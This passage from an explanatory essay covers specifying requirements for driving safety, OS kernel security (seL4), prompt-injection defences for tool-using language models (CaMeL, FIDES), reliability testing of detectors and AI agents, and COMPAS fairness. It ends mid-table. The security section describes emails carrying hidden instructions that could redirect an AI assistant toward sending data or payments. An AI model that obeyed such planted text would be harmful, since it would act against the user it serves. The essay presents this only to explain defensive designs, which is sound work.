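Measurements can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². Deciding how often is acceptable, and how much delay other travellers should put up with to make a crash rarer, is a value judgment, even when the requirement is called "safety". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar judgment when they aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite, because, they argue, society will expect this of machines. They also point out that a road test of such a target would take some 30 billion miles and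 would have to start again after every change to the planning software. That is a good argument for using a formula, but it doesn't determine which values to put in it.

They acknowledge that if b_lead is very large, the assumptions rarely fail but the car drives extremely defensively, so they want regulators to set the values. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that the method need not slow traffic, since it keeps cars out of dangerous situations without reducing speed everywhere. Lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, by comparison, lengthens travel times by 66 per cent. RSS may well slow traffic less than a lower speed limit would, but a following distance of 111 metres would still affect traffic more than one of 66 metres.

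### What the theorem promises

The full model also covers lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. Its main theorem states that no collision can occur if all road users follow the rules, a situation Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". The result for ordinary traffic is weaker. If two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule and is responsible under the model.

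When the car in front blocks the view of the road ahead, a crash may happen for which nobody is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower may have no room to swerve and may hit it. The follower broke no rule, because under the model, a driver may assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance too. The driver who swerved did break a rule but was not in the collision. The paper acknowledges this gap.

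The theorem does not guarantee that other people will follow the rules or that the brakes will work, and it assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. It also does not measure harm, so a scrape in a car park and a fatal crash both count as collisions.

The following car may rely on the leader braking at no more than b_lead, so the model also requires cars never to brake harder than that. Read literally, a limit of 8 m/s² would forbid a car that can brake at 10 m/s² from doing so for a child in the road. Protecting the people in the car behind by putting the child at greater risk may be defensible, but it is plainly an ethical choice.

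### Who sets the assumptions

IEEE, an international engineering association, describes its standard IEEE 2846 as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of safety models for automated driving must consider. A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose and check values for these assumptions. IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

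According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), an amendment has just added more scenarios and road users. The report lists eight voting members of the working group, all of them companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Most build automated vehicles or supply parts for them. Regulators occasionally attend as observers, and no voting member represents pedestrians. The companies probably know more than anyone about how other drivers behave, but they also gain from assumptions that let their cars drive closer together.

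Governments have set some numbers themselves. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version applied up to 60 km/h and fixed the following distance with a table of time gaps. The gap at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, in the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database. With the response time, acceleration and leader's braking used above, RSS would require 49 metres at this speed if the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and 33 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². A gap of 26.7 metres would be enough only if the follower braked at about 7.5 m/s² or harder. According to the Korean expert in a negotiating record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, traffic rules governed the time gaps, and the reference values for braking came from Regulation 13-H, which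 deals with car brakes.

The version of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) in force since January 2023 raises the system's top speed to 130 km/h. It forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex contains two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help decide whether a person could have prevented a given crash. The first brakes fully once a measure, such as the time left before a collision, crosses a threshold. The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, can respond to a growing risk with milder braking.

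*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where those drivers had avoided a collision. A manufacturer could therefore meet this benchmark with a system that does worse than the people in the recordings. Both models are precise enough to run on a computer, but nobody had previously checked them against human behaviour in real emergencies.

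In 2025, governments adopted a supplement on restarting the system and changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025). The larger change came on 24 June 2026, when a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and have their safety management audited, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

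Proposed guidance on these rules treats the careful driver as a general concept. According to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. One company could therefore use RSS and another crash statistics, and both might win approval with different following distances. Manufacturers would make more of the judgment themselves, and the authorities would decide whether it is convincing.

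### Blame, harm and reasonable care

A car can satisfy RSS and still kill someone. In an example from the original paper, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to drive past at normal speed because, if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car "is not responsible" for hitting them. People who care about the number of deaths, regardless of fault, will find this requirement too weak.

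Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly answer this by requiring a car with right of way to still brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance, and to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. These duties make RSS much stricter than a rule about who had the green light. But they apply once something has gone wrong, and they don't require the car to slow down beforehand when the person at the kerb is a small child.

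Unusual road users are a problem for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian standing on a residential street reacts within half a second and accelerates and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², so the car only has to stay 50 centimetres away. The model also allows a car to assume that nobody hidden behind a parked vehicle will suddenly run out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a driver who prepared for every possible hidden person could hardly move. Koopman and colleagues agree that this would produce permanent gridlock, but suggest letting the car's caution depend on context. If a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car should slow to a crawl because a child may follow. This is closer to what people mean by careful driving, but it replaces a fixed assumption with an estimated probability, and someone has to choose the probability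 at which the car slows down.

Lawyers may also object that "reasonable" is a legal standard, which courts apply to the facts of each case. The RSS paper accepts that the norms behind the duty of care are fluid and that courts clarify them over time. It offers one interpretation of that duty and leaves regulators to set the parameter values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. It also rewrites the RSS rules in deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions, so that a computer can check what follows from them. Even if a car kept the 66 metres its regulator approved, a court could still find that this was too close on a particular wet evening.

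## Security: a verified operating-system kernel and rules for AI agents

The formula for following distance assumes that other drivers behave reasonably. A security policy cannot assume this about an attacker, but some security policies are still easy to write down. One example from Clarkson and Schneider is that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. If t[i] is the i-th state in a run t, the formula is:

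there are no i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write

This trace property is also a safety property, because nothing the program does later can take back what it sent. But the rule is crude, because it forbids a program from fetching a web page after reading a font file and allows it to send out a password the user has just typed.

People usually want to keep secrets from outsiders. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, comes closer to this by requiring that commands from people with secret clearance not change what everyone else sees. An inspector cannot check this from a single run, because if an outsider sees the number 7, the inspector also has to know what the outsider would have seen if the secret had been different.

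### How a secure design can become a leaky program

Engineers often start with a loose specification and make it more definite step by step, which is called refinement. For example, a specification might let a program answer waiting requests in any order, while the finished program always answers the oldest first. Refinement only removes possible runs, so every trace property proved for the specification also holds for the finished program.

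A program can violate noninterference even if it implements a specification that satisfies it. For example, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and a programmer could implement it as one that always outputs the secret bit.

Even the original system is secure only in a weak sense, because the policy covers which outputs are possible but not how likely they are. An outsider who sees a single 1 learns nothing for certain, since a 1 was possible whatever the secret was. But if the system picks each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times out of three, so an outsider who can run it repeatedly will soon work out the secret.

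A stricter policy called observational determinism avoids the problem. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the public input, o is the output that outsiders see, and G means "at every moment". The policy requires two runs with the same public input to look the same from outside. Removing runs cannot break this policy, since every pair that remains already satisfied it. The system with three choices violates the policy even before any runs are removed.

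### Checking two copies of a program

A tool built for ordinary safety properties can check some of these two-run policies after a small change to the program. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, give this short example, in which h is secret and l is public:

if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0

The check works as follows:

1. Make a second copy of the program with new variable names: if h′ = 0 then l′ := 1 else l′ := 0.
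2. Join the two copies into one program that runs the first and then the second.
3. Assume that l = l′ at the start, and let h and h′ have any values.
4. Check that l = l′ at the end.

With h = 0 and h′ = 5, the joined program ends with l = 1 and l′ = 0, so the check fails and these two values of h are the counterexample. The program never copies h into l, but the final value of l reveals whether h is zero.

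This technique is called self-composition. Clarkson and Schneider extend it to k-safety properties, for which at most k finite runs are enough to show any violation, by checking k copies of the system side by side. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. Detecting a violation may take k runs, since each run might output only one share.

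Other security policies do not fit this method. Generalised noninterference, a version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with what outsiders see in the other. No finite collection of runs can refute this, because the system might still have the missing run outside that collection.

Such policies also take more work to check. According to Finkbeiner, the memory needed to check observational determinism grows only with the logarithm of the system model's size. In general, though, each further switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" in a formula adds another exponential to the complexity of checking it.

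### What the seL4 team proved

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs and mainly keeps those programs isolated from one another. Its developers in Sydney finished the first proof about its code in July 2009.

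Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the main results and what they cost:

| Result | What the proof compares | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness: the C code does only what its specification allows | the code and the specification | 11 person-years, plus 9 for reusable tools |
| Integrity: no program changes data without authority | the state before and after a kernel call | 7.4 person-months |
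| Confidentiality: no program learns data without authority | two runs that differ in the secret | 40.7 person-months |

Designing and writing the kernel itself took only 2.2 person-years. Heiser puts the original correctness proof at 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, and says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. The proof work also improved the C code by uncovering 144 defects, in addition to the 16 already found through early use of the kernel.

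Integrity took little effort to prove because the team could prove it for the specification, which is much simpler than the code. Functional correctness then ensured that the result also held for the code. This works for integrity because one can detect an unauthorised change by comparing the state before and after a single kernel call.

For confidentiality, the team divided the system into partitions, each with its own programs and data. Suppose partition Q is running and has no permission to send information to partition P. The proof takes two states that look the same to P but may differ in everything else, including Q's data. After one step from each, the resulting states must also look the same to P.

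The team ran into the refinement problem because the original specification left some choices open, as if it allowed a public variable to become either 0 or 1. Code could satisfy such a specification and still leak another partition's secret by making the choice according to that secret. The team therefore wrote a second version of the specification without any free choices that a partition could observe. Writing it and repairing existing proofs took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. The team also gave the kernel a fixed schedule for the partitions, because the original scheduler could let one partition's behaviour affect when another ran.

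The confidentiality proof required only the new scheduler and one other minor change to the C code. But it revealed many channels through which partitions could communicate, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The theorem excludes these channels by restricting how engineers may configure the system. For example, they must switch off all interrupts except the timer, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for events.

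### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs do not cover about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works correctly and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, which the Foundation says it knows to be false.

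The main omission is time. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate it with a program that counts a secret number down to zero:

while h > 0 do h := h − 1

The program outputs nothing, so it satisfies observational determinism. But it takes longer when h is larger, so anyone who times it can learn something about h. In a real computer, one program can also affect another's speed through the cache, a small, fast memory that they share. None of the formal models in the seL4 proofs include time, so the theorem provides very little assurance about such leaks.

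*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an experimental version of seL4 from 2019 that performs extra operations when it switches between protected groups of programs, and aims to build on the existing confidentiality proof. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the attempt to prove the absence of timing channels relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. Such a proof would only help on processors that satisfy the contract. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, September 2026) still discusses the next steps towards verification.

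Some of the other assumptions have failed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* reports a flaw in which precisely timed actions could overwrite another thread's processor register. The flaw affected verified Arm configurations because the proofs assume that the kernel switches threads correctly. The Foundation rated its severity as medium.

The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, which thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues. None of this contradicts the theorems. It supports the Foundation's argument that reviewers can use a short list of assumptions to decide where to look, although attackers can use the list in the same way.

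The proofs also cover only some versions of the kernel. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was finished in 2026. Most current computers have several processor cores, but Heiser notes that the verification still applies only to a single core.

### Policies around a language model

A language model with access to tools can read a user's email and files and then send messages or make payments. Some of the text it reads comes from strangers and may contain instructions the user never gave. Nobody has a formula for how the model will react to every such text, so two designs put the security policy into ordinary software outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES.

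Suppose a user writes, "Find the builder's invoice in my inbox and email the amount to Ana, my accountant." CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the email, extract the amount, look up Ana's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second language model, which has no tools and can only return the amount.
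3. The interpreter labels the amount with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything calculated from the amount inherits these labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that the address come from the user's contacts and that its owner be allowed to read the contents. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

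Text in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees the invoice. The simple rule about files and networks would not work here, because the assistant must read something before it can send the amount. Labels allow a more precise rule about which data may go to whom.

Labels also have to cover indirect leaks. If the program sends "large bill" when the amount exceeds 1,000 and "small bill" otherwise, neither message contains the amount, but each reveals something about it. The program that tests whether h is zero has the same problem. In CaMeL's strict mode, everything that depends on such a test also inherits the label of the tested value.

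Noninterference is defined by comparing several runs, but the interpreter monitors only one, so it conservatively keeps the label on any result computed from a labeled value. If a program multiplies the secret amount by zero, the result is always zero and reveals nothing, but it still carries the label. The interpreter will therefore block some harmless actions.

FIDES also tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness, but its model plans one step at a time. Once the model has read untrusted text, its later decisions are untrusted too. FIDES can avoid this by storing the text in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model needs a fact from the text, a separate model can extract it in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves much less room for hidden instructions.

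These restrictions make some tasks impossible. A request to "do whatever the email from my manager asks" is a problem for CaMeL, because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to see. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system solved 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that involve office work, banking, travel and messaging. A revised version later in 2025 reported 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. These percentages depend on the models and the tasks, so they could be quite different for another user, but the guarantee is meant to hold for every run, even when the model makes a mistake.

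The guarantee also depends on correct labels, a sensible policy and an interpreter without relevant bugs. Neither paper offers a machine-checked proof of its software like the one for seL4. The policy covers only where data may go and which actions may follow from it. In the invoice example, it doesn't cover whether the model has understood the invoice or whether the builder has charged a fair price. If the second model misread 1,500 as 15,000, the interpreter would still send the incorrect amount to the accountant.

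### Which attacker the formula describes

Klein and colleagues give three reasons security proofs fail: the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property does not mean what people thought. Machine checking makes the first very unlikely. The other two depend on a threat model, a description of what an attacker can see and do.

Clarkson and colleagues argue that attackers with different powers may require different information-flow policies. The countdown program is secure against someone who sees only its output, but not against someone with a clock. The system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret may be acceptable if its choices hide the secret statistically, but not if the attacker can influence them. Because one can write an exact formula for each of these attackers, security is easy to specify once the attacker is stated, and the rule of thumb is right to that extent.

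Choosing which attacker to assume is harder. A program that leaks nothing to an observer with a clock also leaks nothing to the same observer without one, so engineers can often deal with a stronger attacker by making the requirement stricter. But they have no complete list of what attackers can observe. Klein and colleagues mention that hardware might have an undocumented feature that the kernel never uses and therefore never clears. The formula for following distance has a similar gap, since a driver might brake harder than the formula allows for, but drivers rarely look for such gaps the way attackers do.

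Someone with authority over the data also has to decide which information may flow. A password checker must reveal whether a password is correct, which strict noninterference forbids. Clarkson and colleagues solve this by writing the exception into the formula. The seL4 theorem holds for many policies, including careless ones that let two partitions read each other's data. In the invoice example, the user may be happy for Ana to see the amount but not the builder's bank details, and a company may have stricter rules than the user. The software can enforce either choice.

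## Reliability: recognising pedestrians and counting failures

An assistant that misreads the builder's invoice and sends the accountant the wrong amount has followed its security policy but failed at reliability, which Wing describes with the question "does the system do the right thing?" Everyone who reads the invoice agrees on the amount, and ethics plays no part in the failure, but nobody has a formula that finds the right number on every possible invoice. Even when the right answer is clear, people usually want to know how often a system gets it right, which depends on the cases it is given.

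### A predicate nobody can write

To a computer, a colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255. The obvious requirement on a pedestrian detector f is:

for every image x, f(x) = "pedestrian" if and only if pedestrian(x)

A specification would have to define the predicate pedestrian(x) in terms of those 1.8 million numbers. In the aircraft property φ₃, "directly ahead" was a range for a single angle. A definition of "pedestrian" would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and a man in a wheelchair, but exclude a life-sized figure on a poster. Two people looking at the photographs would nearly always agree, but neither could write down the rule they were using. Replacing the neural network with hand-written software wouldn't help, because the requirement would still lack a definition of "pedestrian".

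Developers therefore use photographs that people have labelled. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this "data as specification". The requirement that f give the right label for each photograph in a collection is precise, but doesn't cover photographs outside the collection.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. For an emergency-braking system, Seshia writes this as

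G (dist(car, object) > Δ)

where Δ is the minimum distance and G, as before, means "at every moment". A simulator can check this formula easily, because it stores the exact position of every object. On a real road, someone has to decide what counts as an object. If everything counts, the car must brake for a plastic bag. If only people and vehicles count, the formula again needs a definition of "pedestrian". The car also has to estimate the distance with its own sensors, which may be the part that fails. Still, after a collision, anyone can see that the car violated the requirement, without having to define a pedestrian in pixels.

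### Which mistakes cause a crash

A requirement on the whole car also makes it possible to separate harmless recognition errors from dangerous ones. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for a simulated car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and a neural network that decides whether the picture shows a car. The requirement was simply that the distance stay above zero. Their method works as follows:

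1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulate many starting speeds and distances. If the car crashes even so, the network is not to blame.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong. If the car still stops in time, the network's answer doesn't matter.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect network and unsafe with the useless one. Only here can a recognition error cause a crash.
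4. Generate pictures for these conditions, varying the other vehicle's position and the brightness, and look for pictures that the real network gets wrong.
5. Simulate the whole car with those errors.

AlexNet, a well-known image classifier and one of the networks tested, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. The table shows what happened in some of these cases.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result when AlexNet missed the vehicle |
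|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | no collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | no collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | collision |

The network made the same mistake each time, and only simulating the speed, radar and brakes shows which mistakes matter. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the stationary vehicle to one side in the 27 mph case, the network recognised it and the car stopped. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than five metres away, but this made no difference because the system uses the camera only beyond 30 metres.

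In another simulator, a network had to detect cows on the road. It was right on 95 per cent of its validation images, but most of the errors that Dreossi and colleagues then found and simulated led to a collision. A developer could not have predicted this from the accuracy figure alone.

The method searches for counterexamples by sampling, so it cannot prove that there are none. Its pictures of vehicles also came from a single desert road. A similar search for counterexamples in pedestrian recognition would need realistic pictures of people in many poses, clothes and places, and someone would have to decide when there were enough.

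### Robust and wrong

Where a learned system has no formal specification, Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, notes that formal analysis can still examine whether its answers stay stable when the input is disturbed. The most common version is local robustness. For a given image x₀ and a permitted change δ, it requires:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, f(x) = f(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖ measures how far apart two images are, for example by the largest change in any of the 1.8 million numbers. The solvers described for the aircraft networks can prove such formulas for some networks. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods for this purpose.

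The formula needs no definition of a pedestrian, which makes it convenient but limits what it guarantees. As *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, it compares the network's output for similar images with its output for x₀. Suppose x₀ shows a pedestrian and the network classifies it as "empty road". If it classifies every similar image the same way, it is locally robust and the proof succeeds. A network that classifies everything as "empty road" passes for every image and every δ.

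Developers can replace f(x₀) with the correct label for photographs that someone has labelled. But the guarantee still covers only the neighbourhoods of those photographs, and change in pixel values is a poor measure of what matters on a road. If δ allows each pixel value to change by at most 8, the guarantee doesn't cover the same scene when a passing cloud darkens the whole picture by 20.

A stricter requirement, that any two images within δ of each other get the same label, would cover all images. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out that this makes no sense for a classifier. With a δ of 8, one can turn any photograph of a pedestrian into any photograph of an empty road in at most 32 steps, and the requirement does not allow the label to change at any step. The two photographs must therefore get the same label, so only a network that gives every image the same label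 can meet the requirement.

Seshia's "semantic robustness" varies the scene instead of the pixels. A renderer turns a description of the scene, such as the position and colour of a car, into a picture. The AI system must then give similar answers for similar scenes. If the description records whether a pedestrian is present, one can require the answer to be correct as well as stable. Terrier similarly notes that a simulator can serve as the formal specification. A proof would then cover every pedestrian the simulator can draw, but people would still have to judge how closely these resemble real ones.

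### Averages and probabilities

For a system that will sometimes fail, the natural requirement is a limit on how often it fails. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two limits on mean response time. Requiring a mean of at most one second within each run is a trace property, while requiring it over all runs is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Suppose each run has one request, 99 runs take half a second and one takes 20 seconds. The slow run violates the first requirement, but the system satisfies the second because the mean over all 100 runs is about 0.7 seconds.

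Their formula for the second rule puts all response times into a set and takes the mean. Read literally, it gives a different result in this example, because a set contains each value only once. The 99 equal times count as one, so the result is the mean of 0.5 and 20, which is 10.25 seconds. The figure an operator wants depends on how often each response time occurs, so the formula needs counts or probabilities.

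Probabilistic model checking supplies these by working with a model that assigns a probability to each step. Suppose a car's camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, its radar misses 2 per cent, and the car hits a pedestrian only if both miss. If the misses are independent, this happens in 0.02 per cent of encounters. A model checker can calculate the probability q of at least one collision within k encounters from the probability for k − 1:

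q(k) = 0.0002 + 0.9998 × q(k − 1), starting from q(0) = 0

For 1,000 encounters, the result is about 18 per cent, so the tool has proved that the risk is below 20 per cent without simulating any encounters.

But the proof holds only for this model. If heavy rain affects both sensors, half of the camera's misses might coincide with the radar's. The camera still misses 1 per cent and the radar 2 per cent, but now both miss in 0.5 per cent of encounters, and a collision within 1,000 encounters is almost certain. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by assuming a range. If both sensors miss in between 0.01 and 0.03 per cent of encounters, the risk is at most about 26 per cent. Someone still has to justify the range, usually with test results.

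### How many trials a small failure rate needs

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough failure-free trials that a system with a rate of p or more would get through them at most 5 per cent of the time:

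(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

n ≈ 3 / p

Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to support the claim that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one failure occurs, they need about 475 trials in total.

American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. RAND, an American research institute, published this figure in 2016 as the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as those drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover it.

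Aviation aims for much lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing for this directly would take three billion hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Mobileye's target is equally strict. Even if no one died in the 30 billion test miles mentioned earlier (a billion hours at 30 mph), they would give only about 63 per cent confidence that the cars met it. Reaching 95 per cent would take 90 billion miles without a death.

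Engineers can reduce the testing needed by combining tests with a probability model. If each of two components fails in at most one hour in 32,000, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Testing each component takes only about 96,000 hours. This saving depends on independence, and the camera and radar did not fail independently in heavy rain.

### Measuring AI agents

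An AI agent can attempt hundreds of software tasks in a day, so trials are much quicker to run than on the road. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses such trials to estimate an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it should succeed a given share of the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an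 upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still described such capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 2.4 hours. On the same curve, its 99 per cent horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

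That last figure is also the least trustworthy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally difficult for the AI systems. In that range, a small change in the measured success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. METR's curve is therefore a better guide to what a model can sometimes do than to what it can do almost every time.

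METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that the tasks are scored automatically and that few of them punish a single mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. This is one commentator's reading of one company's data, but it fits the general problem that a success rate applies only to the kind of task measured.

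Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measured reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance (GAIA) and one for customer service (τ-bench). One of their twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The measure therefore has to be read alongside accuracy.

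Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability scores improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general assistance tasks. Recent models estimated their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules, but they often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions, although they coped well with simulated technical faults.

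Five runs provide little information about an agent's reliability on a single task. An agent that fails 45 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row. Averages over many tasks are more informative, provided the tasks are marked correctly. On the customer-service benchmark, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, some agents looked overconfident because they were confident in correct answers that were marked wrong.

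Counting failures requires ethical judgment again when they differ in severity. The Princeton safety score weights each violation of a rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how much harm it could do, and a language model judges which rules an agent has broken. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1 per cent. A customer whose data the second agent exposes may not accept that the two are equally safe. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters.

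### What remains true when the data change

Proofs of φ₃ and the lending limit hold regardless of how often each input occurs. Similarly, a proof of local robustness around one photograph holds in any city. But new conditions may produce more inputs outside the region that the proof covers.

A failure rate from testing applies to the mixture of cases in the test. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error in 1 of 10,000 encounters by day and 1 of 1,000 by night. With 10 per cent of encounters at night, the overall rate is 1.9 in 10,000. If the company starts a night service and the share rises to 50 per cent, the rate becomes 5.5 in 10,000, although the software is the same. If testers establish an upper limit on the error rate for day and night separately, the higher limit holds for every mixture of the two, as long as the rates within each condition stay the same. Testers then need a full set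 of trials for each condition.

A guarantee can also hold when the data change by a limited amount. If no kind of case becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can at most triple. Under the looser assumption that the new data differ from the old in at most 1 per cent of cases, the failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point. That increase is tolerable for a detector that fails in 5 per cent of cases, but it makes a claim of one failure in a billion worthless. The old test results cannot justify either assumption about future data, so the justification has to come from elsewhere.

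If electric scooters appear on the road but were absent from the test, the measured error rate sets no limit on errors involving scooters. It also sets no limit on errors when an attacker searches for the rare inputs that fail and uses only those. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such attacks from their measurements. They recommend repeating the tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as its databases, tools and users change.

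## Fairness: a criminal risk score and definitions that conflict

An overall error rate does not show which groups the errors affect. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, found that COMPAS was about equally accurate for black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. In both groups, it ranked about 62 per cent of pairs of defendants correctly by risk. But its mistakes affected the two groups differently, which ProPublica called bias in 2016. The developer replied with another definition of fairness, which the program met.

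### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked whether the police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years. It counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

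| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
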